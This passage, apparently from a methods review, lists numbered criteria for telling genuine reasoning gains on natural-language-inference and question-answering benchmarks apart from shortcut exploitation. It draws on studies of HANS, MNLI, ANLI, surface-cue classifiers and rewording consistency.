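3. **Neither class pays for the other.** In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, adding diagrams of the sentences' meaning raised GPT-4o's HANS accuracy from 82% to 87% but cut its MNLI accuracy from 91% to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences in wording, so the model answered "non-entailment" too often. A HANS gain can therefore mislead as well.

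4. **Surface cues don't produce a similar gain.** Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six features, including length, hedging and the number of negations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, it reached 0.64 on MNLI and 0.59 on SNLI, and less on ANLI. A low result rules out only the cues tested, as the classifier based on single words and word pairs still beat chance on ANLI.

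5. **Models unrelated to the target gain too.** Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the target to judge how hard the test is.

6. **The answers survive rewording.** *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models the same underlying problems in different vocabularies and measures both accuracy and consistency. Both are necessary, since a model that always answers "entailment" is perfectly consistent.

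7. **The outside test can detect the shortcut in question.** In the question-answering study by Štefánik and colleagues, averaging five outside datasets ranked models less accurately by their reliance on shortcuts than TriviaQA did alone (0.76 against 0.81). Adding more tests is no substitute for choosing the right one.

8. **Fresh pairs with agreed labels show the gain as well.** The new pairs in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* meet this standard only in part, because most have a label from a single volunteer. They are also too easy to measure much further progress, as all eight language models already score at least 93% on those without MNLI's cues.
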